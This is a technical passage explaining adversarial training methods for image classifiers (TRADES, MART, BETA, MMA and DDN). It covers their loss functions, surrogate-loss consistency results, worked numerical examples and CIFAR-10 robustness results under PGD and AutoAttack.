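Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, L is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and D measures how far apart the outputs on the clean and perturbed images are. For D, the paper uses the cross-entropy between the two outputs, and the released code uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), for clean probabilities p and perturbed probabilities q. The two differ by a term that depends only on the clean output, so the same perturbation maximises both.

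Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "cat", "dog" and "lorry", and a perturbation changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The clean cross-entropy is 0.36 and the KL divergence is 0.21. With 1/λ = 1 the total loss is 0.57, and with 1/λ = 6 it is 1.61, most of it from the KL term.

The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. On the line with alternating labels, a weight near zero favours the classifier that follows the labels, and a very large weight favours the constant answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As they raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then to 81.7%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and then to 50.6%.

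TRADES starts the attack from a tiny random perturbation and then takes PGD steps. Without that initial perturbation, the model's outputs on the clean and attacked inputs would be identical, so the divergence would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero.

The divergence doesn't use the true label, so TRADES can also compute that term on unlabelled images. However, when the network misclassifies an image, the term is small if the network gives the same wrong answer for every perturbation within the budget. Only the cross-entropy on clean images trains the network towards the right answer.

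### What the TRADES theorem covers

The theorem behind TRADES concerns two classes. Let f(x) be the score, with the label y equal to 1 or −1, and let φ be a surrogate loss applied to the product f(x)·y. Zhang and colleagues prove that

robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(A − A*) + average of max { φ(f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

where R* is the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach, A is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and A* is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate loss into a limit on excess clean error. For the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − t}, it leaves the number unchanged.

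The result holds for every data distribution, every score function and every positive λ. The loss φ must be non-negative and at least 1 at zero. It must also be classification-calibrated, which means that whenever one label is more likely than the other, every score that favours the less likely label has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The boundary term works because a perturbation that reaches the decision boundary makes f(x)·f(x + δ) zero, so each boundary error adds at least φ(0) ≥ 1 to the sum.

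A second theorem shows that, for losses that vanish at large scores, the bound can't be improved in general, because some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to it. It may still be loose for a particular network. Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST ones and threes and called the difference between its two sides very small. The difference was about 0.6 percentage points, but the robust error was also about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

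The algorithm departs from the theorem by dropping ψ⁻¹, finding the maximum only approximately, and extending to many classes with what the paper calls a heuristic. The KL divergence also lacks the property that the bound relies on. If a perturbation changes two probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the prediction flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The cross-entropy between the same two outputs is 0.694, slightly above ln 2, so it still registers the flip.

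In the original experiments on a larger CIFAR-10 network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The winning entry in a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions was also based on TRADES. It beat the runner-up by 11.4% in average l2 perturbation length, an estimate of the boundary distance.

### More weight on misclassified images

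MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) addresses the images that the network already gets wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). The attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy with the true label. With p for the clean probabilities and q for the perturbed ones, the trainer then minimises

−ln q_y − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of q_k) + c·(1 − p_y)·KL(p, q)

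where c is a constant. The first two terms raise the true class's probability on the perturbed image and lower that of its strongest rival, so a stable wrong answer no longer gets a low loss. The factor 1 − p_y gives the divergence more weight where the network is unsure or wrong. An image whose true class gets a clean probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one whose true class gets 0.1 has a weight of 0.9.

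MART's advantage depends on the attack used to measure it. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained several methods on CIFAR-10 and averaged three runs of each. With a ResNet-18, MART was 1.5 points more accurate than TRADES under ten-step PGD, but 0.7 points less accurate under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.9 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The ranking also reversed with a wider network. On the ResNet-18, MART and ordinary PGD training both reached 46.7% under AutoAttack. On two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, however, MART was 0.3 to 1.1 points more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack.

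PGD raises the cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's attack lowers the logit gap, and AutoAttack includes a version of PGD that lowers a rescaled gap. The reversal plausibly occurs because MART makes high cross-entropy harder to reach without removing as many of the errors.

Wang and colleagues also propose a new divergence term. They make two randomly altered copies of an image, for example with different crops, and let the attacker perturb both. The network's output on a weighted average of the two perturbed copies should match the same weighted average of its outputs on the two clean copies. They combine this term with smaller perturbations for images near the boundary, so the main results reflect the combined effect of both changes.

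Adding the combination to PGD training on the ResNet-18 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9% and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7%. But an earlier method, which only trains the network to give similar outputs for the perturbed copies, reached 47.7% under AutoAttack, and the 0.2-point difference is no larger than the variation between runs. On the wider network, the combination beat the earlier method by 0.9 points.

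### Where cross-entropy leads the attack astray

With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the logit gap. It rises whenever the gap falls, so the same perturbation maximises the cross-entropy and minimises the gap. The search for that perturbation can still differ between the two losses, because cross-entropy flattens when the network is confident and the gap does not. In single-precision arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, and that class's logit then drops out of the cross-entropy gradient.

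With more classes, even the worst perturbations can differ, because the cross-entropy depends on all the rivals together:

ln(1 + Σ over k ≠ y of e^(z_k − z_y))

An attacker can raise the cross-entropy by slightly increasing the score of every rival class, but the classifier makes an error only when one rival scores higher than the true class. Suppose there are ten classes and one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, which makes the answer wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first perturbation, even though it doesn't cause an error.

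Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use an example of this kind in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* to argue that the attacker and the trainer should have different losses. A game is zero-sum when one player gains exactly what the other loses, as when the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the trainer minimises. Balcan and colleagues raise a separate objection, that the alternating game can fail to converge even for a linear classifier.

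They also give a linear example in which every step can be worked out. The input has two coordinates, a and b, and the three logits are

z₁ = −b, z₂ = −a, z₃ = a

The input (0, −1) has true class 1. Its logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier is right with a gap of 1. Class 1's lead over class 3 is −b − a, and the dual norm of its weights is √2, so the boundary with class 3 is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away. The l2 budget is 0.8, so some perturbation within it causes an error.

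A perturbation (s, t) changes the logits to 1 − t, −s and s, and the cross-entropy to

ln(1 + (e^s + e^(−s))·e^(t − 1))

Raising t lowers the true class's logit relative to both rivals' logits. Moving sideways raises one rival's logit and lowers the other's, so it adds little to the sum at first. The attack maximises cross-entropy by using the whole budget to raise t. The perturbation (0, 0.8) moves the input to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0. The cross-entropy there is 0.970, but the classifier still answers correctly.

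An attacker who lowers the gap to class 3 moves diagonally instead, by (0.57, 0.57). The logits become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly predicts class 3. The cross-entropy at this error is 0.920, lower than at the correctly classified point. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy misses the error at every budget between 0.71 and 1, so extra steps or restarts can't help.

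### A separate attack for every wrong class

The attack that Robey and colleagues propose, BETA (best targeted attack), maximises the negative logit gap for each wrong class j:

M_j(x + δ) = z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

The attacker runs one search per wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest M_j. If that value is positive, the perturbation causes an error. If it is negative and the searches found the true maxima, no allowed perturbation causes an error. The attacker can therefore solve a differentiable problem that has the same answer as maximising the 0-1 loss, although in practice the searches can stop at local maxima.

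The trainer still minimises cross-entropy, evaluated at the perturbation that BETA returns. Using separate losses for the attack and the training also avoids the switching between rival classes that Ding and colleagues blamed for unstable gradients, because each search targets a single rival class and the trainer doesn't differentiate the gap. A smoother version trains on all the perturbations and gives more weight to those with a larger M_j.

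The guarantee from Mądry and colleagues still holds when both players use cross-entropy, although Robey and colleagues say that this usual choice voids all guarantees of robustness. It holds because every error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper limit on the robust error. The example shows that this limit can be loose and that training may work on points that aren't errors. BETA's loss gives a tighter limit, since it is also at least ln 2 whenever an error exists and never exceeds the maximum cross-entropy.

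When used to test nine of the most robust trained CIFAR-10 networks, BETA gave estimates of robust accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast on average. But AutoAttack's own targeted attack, limited to the same 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. The choice of loss seems to matter more here than the rest of BETA's design.

For training, the comparison used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. In the table, each cell gives the accuracy of the best network saved during training, chosen on separate validation images, and then that of the final network:

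| Training method | Clean | 40-step PGD | 10-step BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% → 83.2% | 45.9% → 39.5% | 43.6% → 40.2% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% → 77.2% | 48.4% → 41.6% | 44.8% → 41.2% | 45.0% → 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% → 85.3% | 45.2% → 45.0% | 44.5% → 44.4% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% → 81.7% | 49.2% → 48.7% | 46.9% → 45.9% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

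The falls in the first two rows show robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then drops as training continues. BETA training largely avoided this, but its advantage was small when the best saved networks were compared. Based on the lowest score in each row, ten-step BETA training led ten-step PGD training by 0.7 points for those networks and by 4.7 points for the final ones. The APGD scores need some caution. The final PGD-trained network had higher accuracy under APGD than under 40-step PGD, so APGD must have missed errors that PGD found.

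BETA training is also much slower. With ten classes, it runs nine searches per image, so ten steps take about 90 gradient computations instead of 10. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a full version would need 999 searches per image. Robey and colleagues attribute the absence of robust overfitting to the better-matched loss. But they didn't compare BETA with nine restarts of PGD, so the extra searching may account for part of the effect.

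### When a low loss doesn't mean few errors

A surrogate loss is consistent if, under perfect attacks, training its average towards the lowest possible value always brings the robust error towards its own lowest possible value. Without an attacker, most common convex losses, such as the hinge and logistic losses, are consistent when the classifier can be any function. (The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−t)), is the cross-entropy for two classes.) This result no longer holds when there is an attacker.

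If a positive example is at 0 and a negative example is at 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move either one to 0.5, so no classifier is robust on both. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier can reach by always predicting the same class.

Now let a classifier give a score of 0.01 to every input below 0.5 and −0.01 to every other input. It is right about both clean examples, but the attacker can push each across the boundary, so its robust error is 100%. Its worst-case cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^0.01) ≈ 0.698 for each example. No classifier can average less than ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because whatever score s it gives to the shared point 0.5, the two losses there average

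½[ln(1 + e^(−s)) + ln(1 + e^s)]

which is lowest at s = 0. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss as close to its minimum as desired, and the robust error stays at 100%.

The same thing happens with any convex loss φ, since the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is never below φ(0). Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex surrogate is consistent under attack. A loss that levels off can avoid the problem. The ramp loss, min{1, max{0, 1 − t}}, gives the classifier with tiny scores an average worst-case loss of 1. A classifier that scores every input at 1 has a loss of 0 on the positive example and 1 on the negative, for an average of ½. Minimising the ramp loss therefore favours the constant answer, which is the right choice here.

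In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed gave a condition for the worst-case version of a loss to be consistent when there are two classes and the classifier can be any function. If the loss φ is continuous, never rises with the score and falls towards zero as the score grows, its worst-case version is consistent on every data distribution exactly when the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is smaller than φ(0) for some s.

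The failure can occur only on data where some robust errors are unavoidable. If the two examples were 2 units apart, a classifier could be robust on both, and its worst-case cross-entropy could approach zero. A loss that low would rule out robust errors. This guarantee is of limited use on CIFAR-10, where the most robust network in the BETA comparison had only 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The ramp loss is flat for badly misclassified examples, so they provide no gradient. Training that maximises the distance has the same practical drawback.

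### Consistency for restricted classifiers

In practice, training searches a limited family of classifiers, which changes the results. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, study whether losses are calibrated for linear classifiers. Calibration is the same requirement as consistency, but applied to one input at a time. They fix the weights' l2 norm at 1 and leave out the constant term, so the size of the score is the distance to the boundary. At an input where both labels are equally likely, a prediction whose score is within ε of zero is never robust, but a convex loss has its lowest average at zero, so no convex loss is calibrated for these classifiers.

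Shifting a non-convex loss sideways can fix this. Bao and colleagues use the ramp min{1, max{0, (1 − t + β)/2}}. Without a shift (β = 0), the losses for scores s and −s add up to 1, so moving a score away from the boundary doesn't lower their average. With a budget of 0.5 and a shift of 0.6, the average falls from 0.8 at s = 0 to 0.65 at s = 1. They prove that this loss is calibrated when β lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

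Convex losses also become calibrated if one label is sufficiently more likely than the other at every input. For the hinge loss, any fixed minimum gap between the two labels' probabilities is enough. For the logistic loss with a budget of 0.1, the more likely label must have a probability above about 52.5% at every input. In an experiment, linear classifiers had to distinguish MNIST zeros from each of the other nine digits. Their robust errors were 26% to 32% with the logistic loss and 3% to 23% with the ramp loss. But the hinge loss, which is also convex, matched or slightly beat the ramp loss on three of the nine pairs.

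Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extend the negative results to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and to the worst-case convex losses that adversarial training uses. A worst-case ramp loss can be calibrated for these networks. However, they also prove that calibration isn't enough for consistency. Without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss of the score is consistent for linear classifiers, and neither is the worst-case version of any such loss.

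Their proof uses points on a disk whose labels flip with chosen probabilities. The flips leave the most robust linear classifier unchanged, but minimising any continuous surrogate gives a very different one. A linear classifier can't adjust its score in one region without affecting others, so minimising the surrogate means trading errors in some regions against errors in others, and the surrogate can weight those errors differently from a simple count. The result contradicted a statement in the first version of the paper by Bao and colleagues, who withdrew the statement when they rewrote the paper.

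Under a stronger assumption, calibrated losses are consistent for linear classifiers. They are consistent if some classifier in the family has no robust errors, and Bao and colleagues note that convex losses also qualify under that assumption.

Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of BETA to future work, but the two-point example partly answers the question. With two classes, the same perturbations maximise the gap and the cross-entropy, so BETA training minimises exactly the usual worst-case cross-entropy and is inconsistent for the same reason. An attack that maximises a better loss finds errors that one using cross-entropy misses, but it doesn't change how much weight training gives to errors that no classifier can avoid.

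## Can a loss at the nearest boundary point stand in for the distance?

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training gives each image its own perturbation budget, whereas changing the attacker's loss leaves the budget the same for every image. For each correctly classified image, MMA training searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary and lowers the cross-entropy there. The perturbation is therefore about as long as the image's current distance to the boundary, and it grows as the boundary moves away. Ding and colleagues describe this as selecting the correct ε for each image.

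### The objective and its replacement

The stated objective contains the distance itself:

min over θ of Σ over correct i of max{0, d_max − d(xᵢ)} + β·Σ over wrong j of L(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here L is an ordinary classification loss, β sets its weight, and d_max caps the distance that training rewards. The hinge works like the one used by Elsayed and colleagues, but it applies to the distance itself instead of the linear estimate. Misclassified images contribute the ordinary loss, which provides a gradient for them where the distance does not.

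The objective has an odd jump at the boundary. With d_max = 3, β = 1 and two classes, an image just on the correct side has a loss of 3, and one just on the wrong side has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Misclassifying the image would therefore lower the total loss. The jump doesn't affect gradient descent, which uses only slopes.

The gradient of the distance is the gradient of the logit gap at the nearest boundary point, divided by the slope of the gap there. Ding and colleagues drop the division. They find an approximate minimal perturbation δ*, hold it constant and minimise

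Σ over correct i with d(xᵢ) < d_max of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ) + Σ over wrong j of L(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

with cross-entropy as L. The distance now only determines where training evaluates the loss and which images take part. Images beyond d_max drop out, as they would under the hinge.

### Why lowering this loss moves the boundary

Ding and colleagues explain the idea with a single input that moves in one direction. In this case, raising the gap at the old boundary point moves the boundary farther from the input. For example, an image at u = 0 might have the gap 2 − u, and an update might change the gap to 0.8(2.5 − u). At the old boundary point, u = 2, the gap rises from 0 to 0.4, and the distance to the boundary grows from 2 to 2.5.

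A fixed budget that reaches beyond the boundary can reward the wrong change, such as the earlier one from 2 − u to 0.4(1 − u), which halves the distance to the boundary. Measuring the loss at the original boundary point, u = 2, does not reward this change, because the gap there falls from 0 to −0.4 and the two-class cross-entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.91.

In higher dimensions, Theorem 2.1 of the MMA paper states that gradient descent on the negative gap at the minimal perturbation increases an image's distance to the boundary, given a suitable step size. The result requires a unique minimal perturbation and applies to one image at a time. An update for a whole batch can push the boundary away from one image and towards another.

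### What the missing slope changes

Dropping the division by the slope doesn't change the direction of the gradient for a single image, but it changes how much each image counts. Suppose one parameter θ affects two images, and their gaps at a distance u from each image are

g_A(u) = 10(1 − u) + 3θ and g_B(u) = (1 − u) − θ

At θ = 0, both distances are 1. Raising θ to 0.1 increases A's distance to 1.03 and reduces B's to 0.9, so the sum of the distances falls, and following the true gradient would lower θ. At the old boundary points, however, A's gap rises by 0.3 and B's falls by only 0.1, so MMA raises θ. Without a cap, it would keep raising θ until the network misclassified B. MMA gives too much weight to images whose gap crosses zero steeply, so it no longer follows the gradient of its original objective. Xu and colleagues criticise MMA for this difference.

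In return, the update can't explode where the gap is nearly flat as it crosses zero. In the earlier example, where the gap is θ − (u − 1)³, the gradient of the distance is 33 at θ = 0.001, but the gradient of the cross-entropy at the boundary point is ½ in size for every positive θ. The nearest boundary point can still switch from one place to another, so ties and jumps remain.

### A smooth maximum over the rivals

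To stop the gradient from switching between rival classes, Ding and colleagues replace the highest rival logit with a smooth maximum:

s(x) = z_y(x) − ln Σ over k ≠ y of e^(z_k(x))

If a picture of a cat has a logit of 4.01 for "dog" and 4.00 for "lorry", the gradient of this smooth gap puts 50.25% of the weight on the dog logit and 49.75% on the lorry logit. Lowering the dog logit by 0.02 swaps these weights, so the gradient hardly changes.

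With K classes, the smooth gap is never above the true gap g and never more than ln(K − 1) below it. For logits of 7, 4 and 1, the gap is 3 and the smooth gap is 2.95. If the two lower logits were both 4, the smooth gap would be 2.31, which is below the true gap by ln 2, the maximum for three classes. With ten classes, the largest possible error is ln 9, about 2.20.

The smooth gap reaches zero no later than the true gap, so the distance to the smooth boundary is a lower bound on the distance to the true one. Suppose the true gap starts at 5 and falls by 1 per unit of distance, with all nine rivals tied. The true boundary is then 5 units away and the smooth boundary is 2.80 units away. Doubling all the logits moves the smooth boundary to 3.90 but leaves the true one at 5. Scaling up the logits during training can therefore increase the smooth distance without changing the true distance, but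 by no more than the initial difference between the two.

Cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^(−s)), so lowering it is the same as raising s. Its gradient is the gradient of −s multiplied by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. On the smooth boundary p_y is exactly one half, so the multiplier is ½ for every image and the loss is always ln 2. The loss at the nearest boundary point is therefore the same for an image 0.1 units from this boundary as for one 10 units away.

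The gradient of this loss can thus replace the gradient of the distance, with the change in weighting already described, but the value of the loss contains no information about the distance. Ding and colleagues choose among the networks saved during training by comparing their average estimated distance on 5,000 held-out images.

### PGD, then bisection

Training needs a boundary point for every correctly classified image. The search has three steps:

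1. Run PGD with a budget equal to the distance found for this image in the previous pass through the data.
2. If the network is still correct at the resulting point, search farther out along the same direction, up to 1.05 times d_max. If it is wrong there, search between the image and that point.
3. Halve the interval repeatedly to find where the smooth gap is zero, and store that length for the next pass.

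On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues use ten PGD steps and ten halvings. The halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length and take little compute because they need no gradients.

The result is only an upper bound on the distance to the smooth boundary, because the search finds a crossing in one direction and a closer one may exist in another. Suppose the gap is 0.5(1 − t) after a move of length t in one direction and 2(1.5 − t) in another. With a budget of 2, the worst point is in the second direction, where the gap is −1 instead of −0.5, and the halving search returns 1.5. In the next pass, PGD uses a budget of 1.5. The first direction now has the lower gap, −0.25 against 0, and the search returns the correct distance of 1. Reusing the previous length can therefore correct an overestimate if PGD finds the worst point and the network has changed little since the last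 pass.

The distance found to the smooth boundary isn't necessarily an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary, since the smooth boundary may be closer. In the example with nine tied rivals, an exact search returns a distance of 2.80, but the nearest error is 5 units away.

### Keeping the loss surface steep

PGD also needs a slope to follow, but networks trained only on the loss above were very flat around their training images. Ding and colleagues were concerned that PGD would return poor boundary points as a result, so they added the ordinary loss on all clean images, weighting it one third and the original MMA loss two thirds. The clean loss increases the gap at each image. Since the gap is still zero at the boundary, it has to fall more steeply in between.

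To check the effect, they attacked each network in two ways. They ran PGD on the network itself, and they also tried perturbations computed on other networks. If the second kind succeeds where the first fails, the network's own gradients have misled PGD. The table gives two runs of each version, with d_max = 32/255 in l∞:

| Training loss | Clean | Own PGD, 8/255 | All attacks, 8/255 | All attacks, 16/255 |
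|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without clean loss, run 1 | 86.1% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 16.0% |
| Without clean loss, run 2 | 86.4% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 16.1% |
| With clean loss, run 1 | 84.4% | 50.2% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| With clean loss, run 2 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 46.0% | 18.2% |

Perturbations from other networks lowered accuracy at 8/255 by a further 7 to 9 points without the clean loss and by 2 to 3 points with it. The clean loss didn't reliably improve robustness at 8/255, but it added 2 to 3 points at 16/255.

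Oddly, the clean loss lowered clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues think this happens because a steeper surface lets PGD find stronger perturbations during training, which shifts the emphasis from accuracy to robustness.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main l∞ comparison used 320 attacks per image. Ten were PGD runs on the network itself, five with cross-entropy and five with the logit gap. The other 310 came from 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. MMA-12, MMA-20 and MMA-32 are networks trained with caps of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255. The last column averages clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

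| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-12 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 26.9% |
| MMA-20 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| MMA-32 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| PGD, growing to 16/255 | 70.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 6.5% | 28.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 30.5% |

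At 8/255, MMA-32 was only 0.7 points more accurate than PGD training with that budget, and its second run was 0.5 points less accurate. Its advantage was at larger perturbations. At 16/255, its accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 12.3% for PGD training, and their clean accuracy was nearly the same.

MMA was also less sensitive to its cap than PGD was to its budget. Raising the MMA cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while raising the PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16.3 points. A high cap does little harm because MMA still gives difficult images short perturbations.

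The area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size equals the average distance, so the last column roughly measures what MMA tries to maximise. The accuracies imply average distances, capped at 32/255, of about 8.1/255 for PGD training at 8/255, 8.9/255 for MMA-32 and 9.3/255 for TRADES. TRADES therefore reached a greater average distance than MMA without estimating any distances, though it used a larger network. Ding and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since TRADES changes the loss and MMA changes the length of the perturbation.

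On MNIST with l∞ perturbations, giving each image its own perturbation length brought no benefit. PGD training with a perturbation limit that grew to 0.45 reached 93.3% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.3, while MMA with a cap of 0.45 reached 92.6%. Ding and colleagues suspect that the task is easy enough for one schedule to suit every image.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on MMA-32 and found an accuracy of 41.4% at 8/255, 5.7 points below Ding and colleagues' figure. For two other networks, the earlier attacks had given accuracies close to AutoAttack's. The network from Mądry and colleagues went from 44.7% to 44.0%, and the TRADES network scored 53.1% under AutoAttack at the almost identical budget of 0.031. Under AutoAttack, MMA-32 went from 2.5 points ahead of the network from Mądry and colleagues to 2.6 points behind it. Both comparison networks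 were larger than MMA-32, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the same score for MMA-32, the lowest of its 75 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best score is 73.7%, from a far larger 2024 network.

Most of the additional errors came from targeting one wrong class at a time. Under AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD, the MMA network's accuracy was 50.1% with cross-entropy, 50.3% with an untargeted, rescaled logit gap, and 41.7% with a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes. Switching to targeted runs lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points for the network from Mądry and colleagues and by 0.9 for TRADES. MMA seems to have stopped untargeted searches, including the kind used in its own training, from finding errors that were still there.

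Ding and colleagues tested for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. On 100 test images, SPSA never succeeded where PGD had failed, so they concluded that masking was unlikely. But MMA-32 kept 55.5% accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients at all, and that was more than it kept under PGD. A gradient-free attack can therefore fail without giving strong evidence that no nearby errors remain.

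### Distances measured in l2

In the l2 tracking experiment, PGD training with a budget of 2.5 left 37.8% of the training images within 0.05 of the boundary, and MMA with a cap of 3 left 20.4%. Much of the difference probably comes from ordinary mistakes, because a misclassified image has distance zero. On test images, the MMA network was wrong 17.9% of the time and the PGD network 34.8%. A smaller PGD budget makes for a fairer comparison. Ding and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack on 1,000 test images:

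| Training | Clean | Average distance | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| MMA, cap 2 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| PGD, budget 1.5 | 76.0% | 1.11 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 |
| MMA, cap 3 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |
| PGD, budget 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |

PGD with a budget of 1 and MMA with a cap of 2 produced almost the same distances. MMA with a cap of 3 nearly matched the average distance of PGD with a budget of 1.5, and its clean accuracy was 5 points higher. Average distance alone would favour the least accurate network in the table, a PGD network that misclassified over a third of the images, because its easy images were very far from the boundary and gave it the largest average.

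### Training on examples from a minimum-norm attack

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) reached a similar method by designing an attack, DDN, that separates the direction of the perturbation from its length. Each step moves the perturbation along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy, then rescales it to a chosen l2 length. That length grows by 5% if the network was still correct and shrinks by 5% if it was wrong. DDN needs no constant to balance length against loss, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack has to search for one for each image.

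DDN is a minimum-norm attack fast enough to use in training. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 steps of DDN took 4.7 seconds and found perturbations with an average length of 0.150. Carlini and Wagner's attack took half an hour and averaged 0.154.

Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images for 200 passes, then on DDN examples only for 30 more, with perturbations no longer than 1. If the nearest error found is 0.3 away, the network trains on that error. If it is 1.7 away, they shorten the perturbation to 1 and train on the resulting point, which the network may still classify correctly. MMA would ignore an image whose nearest error is that far beyond its cap. DDN training therefore works at the boundary for nearby errors and resembles fixed-budget training for distant ones. If an image is already misclassified, the perturbation shrinks at every step, from 1 to about 0.006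 after 100 steps, so the network trains on almost the clean image.

Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of the min-max objective. Lowering the loss at the nearest error doesn't limit the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget. They argue that PGD training only approximates the maximum loss anyway, so the two methods should be compared by experiment.

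In their experiment, the DDN-trained network had 67.6% accuracy at an l2 length of 0.5, and the network from Mądry and colleagues had 56.1%. That comparison is unfair because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against l∞ perturbations. Ding and colleagues' l2 tests provide a better one:

| Training | Clean | Robust at 0.5 | Robust at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
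| DDN examples, at most 1 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% |
| MMA, cap 1 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 37.8% |
| PGD, budget 1 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% |
| MMA, cap 2 | 84.2% | 65.9% | 45.7% |

DDN training and MMA with a cap of 1 performed alike, although the DDN-trained network was 2.5 times as wide. Both were 4 to 6 points more accurate against perturbations of length 1 than PGD training with a budget of 0.5, at a similar clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues didn't test PGD with a budget between 0.5 and 1, which might have performed as well.

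AutoAttack confirmed the l2 scores at length 0.5, with 66.4% for the DDN-trained network and 66.1% for MMA with a cap of 1. Two networks on *RobustBench*, both trained with ordinary PGD, score 67.7% and 69.2%, but they have different designs.

The good agreement in l2 may be due to the low cap. In l∞, perturbations from other networks lowered MMA's accuracy at 8/255 by 0.2 points with a cap of 12/255 and by 3.0 points with a cap of 32/255. In l2, they made almost no difference with a cap of 1, but lowered accuracy at length 2 from 22.1% to 17.9% with a cap of 3. AutoAttack's tests covered the highest l∞ cap and the lowest l2 cap, so they can't separate the effect of the cap from that of the norm.

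## How can fragile examples get special treatment without measuring their distance?

A single perturbation budget is too large for some images and too small for others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that looks like a deer after changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. A network that classifies every image within that budget as a bird will misclassify some real deer. Other pictures still look like their original class after changes of 16/255, so the network could tolerate larger changes to them without losing accuracy.

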